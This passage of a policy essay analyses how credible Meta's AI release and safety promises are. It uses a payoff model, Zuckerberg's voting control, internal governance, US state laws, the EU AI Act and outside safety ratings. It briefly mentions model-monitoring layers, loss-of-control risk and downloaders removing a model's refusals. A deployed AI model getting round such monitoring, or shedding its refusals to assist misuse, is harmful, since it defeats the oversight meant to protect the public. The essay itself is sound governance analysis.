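Anyone can check whether Meta has published a model's weights. But the first promise commits Meta to little, since Meta could keep it by releasing one small model a year.

The second promise commits Meta to more, but outsiders can test a model's weights only after release, when it is too late to withhold them. A penalty for breaking this promise therefore has to deter Meta before release.

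### A payoff example

Suppose that by publishing a model's weights, Meta gains *G* from wider adoption and outsiders' improvements, and loses revenue *L* because people run the model without paying Meta. With no enforcement, a company that cares only about money publishes when *G* is larger than *L*. The figures below are illustrative, in millions of dollars.

| | While the model is Meta's best | Once Meta sells a better one |
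|---|---|---|
| Gain from openness, *G* | 200 | 200 |
| Lost revenue, *L* | 500 | 50 |
| Net result of publishing | −300 | +150 |
| If the model is dangerous | Meta withholds it, as promised | Meta publishes it and breaks its promise |
| If the model is harmless | Meta withholds it, despite its promise of openness | Meta publishes it, as promised |

The model's danger does not affect the result in either column. In the first column, Meta would look careful until it launched a better model. Meta's release of Muse Spark 1.2 followed a similar commercial pattern, though nothing published so far shows that that model was dangerous.

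Enforcement and liability can change the result. Let *P* be the expected penalty for breaking the promise, *H* the expected harm to other people, and *χ* the share of that harm that Meta itself would bear, as in Commey's model. Meta then withholds the model if

*L + P + χH > G*

In the second column, the sum of *P* and *χH* must exceed $150 million. A guaranteed fine of $1 million would make almost no difference, while a 3% chance of a $7 billion fine would be enough. If the expected harm were $5 billion, liability alone would be enough if Meta had to bear more than 3% of it.

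Meta's leaders may care about more than money, and a decent executive would not publish a model he believed would kill people. The example shows what outsiders can count on if they don't know how much weight those leaders would give to an uncertain danger.

### Zuckerberg's case that incentives are enough

Zuckerberg thinks the fourth test matters most. In a post on X on 15 September 2026, he argued that every laboratory has both the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely (Zuckerberg, 2026). He said that people won't want agents that don't do what they ask, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that laboratories also face "significant liability if their models cause harm". CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026) described this as an apparent break with other AI leaders, who had been calling for collective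 action.

It is reasonable to expect customer demand to push a company to prevent accidents, since nobody wants an assistant that deletes their files and a company that sells one will lose business. Customer demand is much less likely to prevent misuse, because a person who wants to make a weapon also wants an agent that does what they ask. In that case, commercial pressure favours the model with fewer refusals.

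Liability could cover misuse, but open weights weaken it. A victim would have to show that Meta was responsible, rather than the stranger who downloaded the model, removed its refusals and used it, and courts have little experience of such cases. Liability also gives a company no further reason to be careful once the damages exceed what it can pay. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million or more when they assess regulations, so a million deaths would come to at least $10 trillion, which no company could pay.

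Zuckerberg also gave an example of restraint, saying that Meta had delayed Muse "for several months to focus on safety and security" without first asking its competitors to do the same. If that was the reason, the delay is evidence that Meta will accept some disadvantage for safety. But he did not say in the post what problem caused the delay or what result ended it, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta would do the same again. The delay also concerned a product launch, not the publication of weights.

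### One shareholder with a majority

Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, according to Meta's *Leadership and governance* page. He also controls most of the shareholder votes. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists seven Chan Zuckerberg holding companies that together had about 56.1% of the voting power on 20 October. Their shares carry ten votes each, so they hold this majority with roughly an eighth of the company's stock.

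The filing also shows how little the other shareholders can do. Meta wanted to amend its charter to create a new class of non-voting shares. The holding companies approved the amendment by written consent, which was the only shareholder approval required. Meta then told the other shareholders that it would not hold a meeting or ask for their votes.

The new shares may weaken the third test. Meta plans to give every shareholder one non-voting share for each share they hold, effective January 2027. If the two kinds of share were worth about the same and Zuckerberg sold all his non-voting shares, he would halve his financial stake but keep all his votes. He would lose less money if a broken promise damaged the company. An agreement with Meta restricts how he may sell these shares, and a special committee of independent directors unanimously recommended the plan.

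Voting control has one advantage for safety. Investors can't force Zuckerberg to publish or sell a model he considers dangerous, whereas a chief executive without a majority might lose his job for refusing. But his control also makes the promise only as reliable as his judgement, and he has changed his mind about openness before.

### Who can change the rules inside Meta

Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk is responsible for updating the framework, under the supervision of the Chief AI Officer. The same two people rate models and approve releases. Meta reviews the framework at least once a year and can update it whenever it considers this appropriate. The April version does not require board approval for changes, and it sets no waiting period before a looser rule applies.

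Employees are another possible check, because they may know that a test was rushed or a result left out. In April, Meta was developing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wished, and promised to protect those who reported in good faith. The reports go to Meta's internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. An employee who thinks one of these two officials approved an unsafe release would therefore be reporting it to that person.

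The safety staff also depend on management for their jobs. In late June 2026, Meta hired specialists from Virtue AI, a safety start-up. About three months later it dismissed staff it had hired from there, according to 전 (2026), *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고*, a Korean report that cites Semafor. A Meta spokesman blamed a clash of working styles and said the company was still concentrating on safety, alignment and risk management. Nothing in the report suggests that the specialists had objected to a release. In *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality*, Austin (2026), who was Meta's vice president of civil rights until March 2025, wonders how many of the company's responsibility teams remain after its layoffs.

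### The board committee

Zuckerberg announced in August that Meta's board would have the power to approve release criteria and audit releases. A new, independent committee will hold that power, according to *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* (Heath, 2026). This would help with the first two tests, because management could no longer set the criteria alone and someone outside management would see the evidence.

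It is less clear whether the committee is working yet. Huxiu's *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026), a Chinese report published the day after the essay, described Meta as still setting up the arrangement. The evidence for the committee so far is Zuckerberg's announcement and Meta's similar pledge at the White House in September. A published charter, named members and a decision about a particular model would be better evidence. Muse Spark Open, released about nine weeks after the essay, would have been a natural first case.

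Heath calls the committee a meaningful internal check but points out that Zuckerberg's votes effectively let him choose the board. He thinks the test will be whether the committee can stop a release "when commercial pressure is at its highest".

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorney general of Delaware agreed not to object on conditions that included the safety committee's authority to halt a release. OpenAI's management therefore can't abolish that authority without answering to a public official. Meta has no comparable arrangement for its committee.

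Meta has already agreed to be bound by outsiders' decisions in another area, content moderation. In 2020 it set up the Oversight Board, which it funds through a separate trust, and agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual Facebook and Instagram posts. The board's advice on general policy is not binding, and in January 2025 Meta rewrote much of its content policy in a way the board later criticised as hasty. A committee that could rule on individual releases but not on the release criteria would have the same weakness. The board's open letter *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (1 October 2026) called for independent oversight of AI as well.

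### Voluntary promises to the US government

An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, so that reviewers could look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to such reviews. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had accepted some form of early testing. The title of a report from the same day, Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), suggests that an agreement with Meta may have been close.

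Zuckerberg's worry about even a month's delay to American models may explain part of the reluctance, since a review could take 30 days. He proposed instead that laboratories share intermediate versions of a model with the government during training, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*. This could warn officials earlier than a final review would. But a model may gain important abilities late in training, so officials would still need to see the final version and have some power to act on what they found.

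On 29 September Meta joined other developers in a broader agreement at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, a team that checks whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. If Meta carries these out, the auditor would be an improvement, because outsiders have so far depended heavily on Meta's own account of its tests. The four layers check whether a company's safeguards work, but they don't specify which models are too dangerous to publish.

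The agreement is voluntary, though the administration was considering whether to turn it into law. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), a critical opinion piece that calls the statement toothless and says Zuckerberg wrote it. A moral obligation has some force, since breaking a promise made beside the president would embarrass a company. But nobody could sue the company for breaking it, and Schelling thought a company's promises were worth having because it could be sued over them.

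### California and New York

California was the first US state to give such promises legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, and must publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a new model.

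The law prohibits large developers from violating their own frameworks or making materially misleading statements about their compliance. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. Parts of Meta's April framework closely match the law, including the figure of 10²⁶ operations, the annual review and the reports to authorities on internal use, so the law has probably already influenced what Meta promises.

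Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a recent quarter, according to PPC Land, which is $1 million in a little over two minutes. The penalty alone would not change a decision like the one in the payoff example. An investigation would hurt the company more than the fine, through bad publicity and documents that other people could use in court.

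The law's other limitation is that each company writes its own thresholds. If Meta materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It could therefore legally loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule, and only then publish the change and its justification, as long as it did so within the 30 days. The public would at least be able to see the change.

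SB 53 is stricter than Meta about comparisons with existing AI models. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information only if people can already get it in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use this exception merely because a rival's AI gives the same dangerous information, whereas Meta's uplift studies may include existing AI models in the baseline.

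New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties on large developers, requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original bill also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. The prohibition would have been the closest either state came to legally requiring developers to withhold a dangerous model, regardless of their own frameworks.

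The future of both laws is uncertain because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Austin says Meta is spending tens of millions of dollars against candidates who favour AI regulation. A company that wanted others to trust its promises would have some reason to welcome a law that punished it for breaking them. Still, a company may honestly believe that a particular law is bad, and many other companies also pay for political campaigns.

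### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act could cost Meta far more. It imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took nearly four times the EU's threshold to train, but less than California's.

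Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act exempts open-source developers from some paperwork, but Constantin points out that the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Meta might not qualify anyway, because the European Commission does not count a licence as open source if large commercial users need a separate agreement.

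Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the quarterly rate PPC Land reports, 3% of Meta's annual advertising revenue is about $7 billion. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, such an order would help mainly if it came before release.

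The strength of this constraint depends on whether the Commission is willing to use its powers against a large American company. In the payoff example, a slightly more than 2% chance of a fine that size would change Meta's decision. Meta could also try to avoid the rules by excluding Europeans from a licence, as it has done for some Llama models, but Europeans could still obtain copies.

The Commission also supported a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta is still bound by the law and has to show in some other way that it complies.

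Kaplan's objection may have been sincere, since the code also covers copyright and general transparency, which have little to do with catastrophe. But xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta could have done the same and accepted a duty to give European officials its safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. That would have helped it with the second test and taken little extra effort if Meta was already doing the work.

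### What outside graders found

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the published policies of twelve companies in March 2025. It looked for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. It found all nine in five companies' policies and eight in version 1.1 of Meta's framework. It did not list Meta among the companies with concrete timelines for evaluations.

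Two other organisations judged how good companies' practices were, as well as whether they existed. SaferAI, a French non-profit, rated the maturity of companies' risk management in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute asked panels of outside experts to grade companies on more than 30 indicators in July and December 2025.

| Grader | Date | Meta | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | March 2025 | 8 of 9 elements | 9 of 9, five companies |
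| SaferAI | July 2025 | 22% | 35%, Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | July 2025 | D (1.06) | C+ (2.64), Anthropic |
| Future of Life Institute | December 2025 | D (1.10) | C+ (2.67), Anthropic |

The results are compatible. METR recorded whether a policy contained a commitment of a certain kind, and Meta's usually did. The other two rated how good the commitments and practices were, and found them weak at Meta and not very strong anywhere. Neither rating is neutral, because grades of this sort depend heavily on which indicators the graders choose, and the Future of Life Institute also campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI.

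All four results predate version 2 of Meta's framework, from April 2026. Graders would probably give Meta more credit for version 2 because it covers loss of control and promises a report on each frontier release, though its looser response to critical models might count against it. None of the graders measured how reliable Meta's promise of openness was.

### The case for discretion

Meta has a serious argument against binding itself more tightly. It calls the evaluation of AI models "a nascent science" and has no fixed set of tests for every model, adding new tests as models improve. It ties its thresholds to catastrophic outcomes because these change less than the abilities of any particular model. Meta also admits that it can't have anticipated every threat.

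The framework's history supports this. If Meta had bound itself permanently to version 1.1 in February 2025, its rule would now omit loss of control and treat a model as critical only if it uniquely enabled a catastrophe. A fixed limit on computing power would also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. A rigid rule can also forbid harmless releases, which would put Meta under pressure to abandon the rule altogether.

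This is a good argument for letting Meta change its tests, but not for letting it change them however it likes. Meta may need to adopt a stricter rule immediately if new evidence of danger appears, but it can usually wait to adopt a looser one. It could promise to apply stricter rules at once and to publish any looser rule 60 days before using it. It could also promise never to apply a looser rule to a model that had already failed the old one. Meta would keep nearly all the flexibility that an immature science requires, and outsiders would have time to object before it published any weights under a looser rule.

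Meta could also give someone else the discretion over releases. Many governments did this with interest rates, because politicians were tempted to cut them before elections and their promises not to were hard to believe. Central bankers still use judgement and change their methods, but they don't have to win the next election. Meta's equivalent would be a committee that could stop a release. Zuckerberg could not replace its members during their terms, and their pay would not depend on Meta's share price. He could use his majority of the votes to create the committee, but he would have to give up some of the power that majority gives him.
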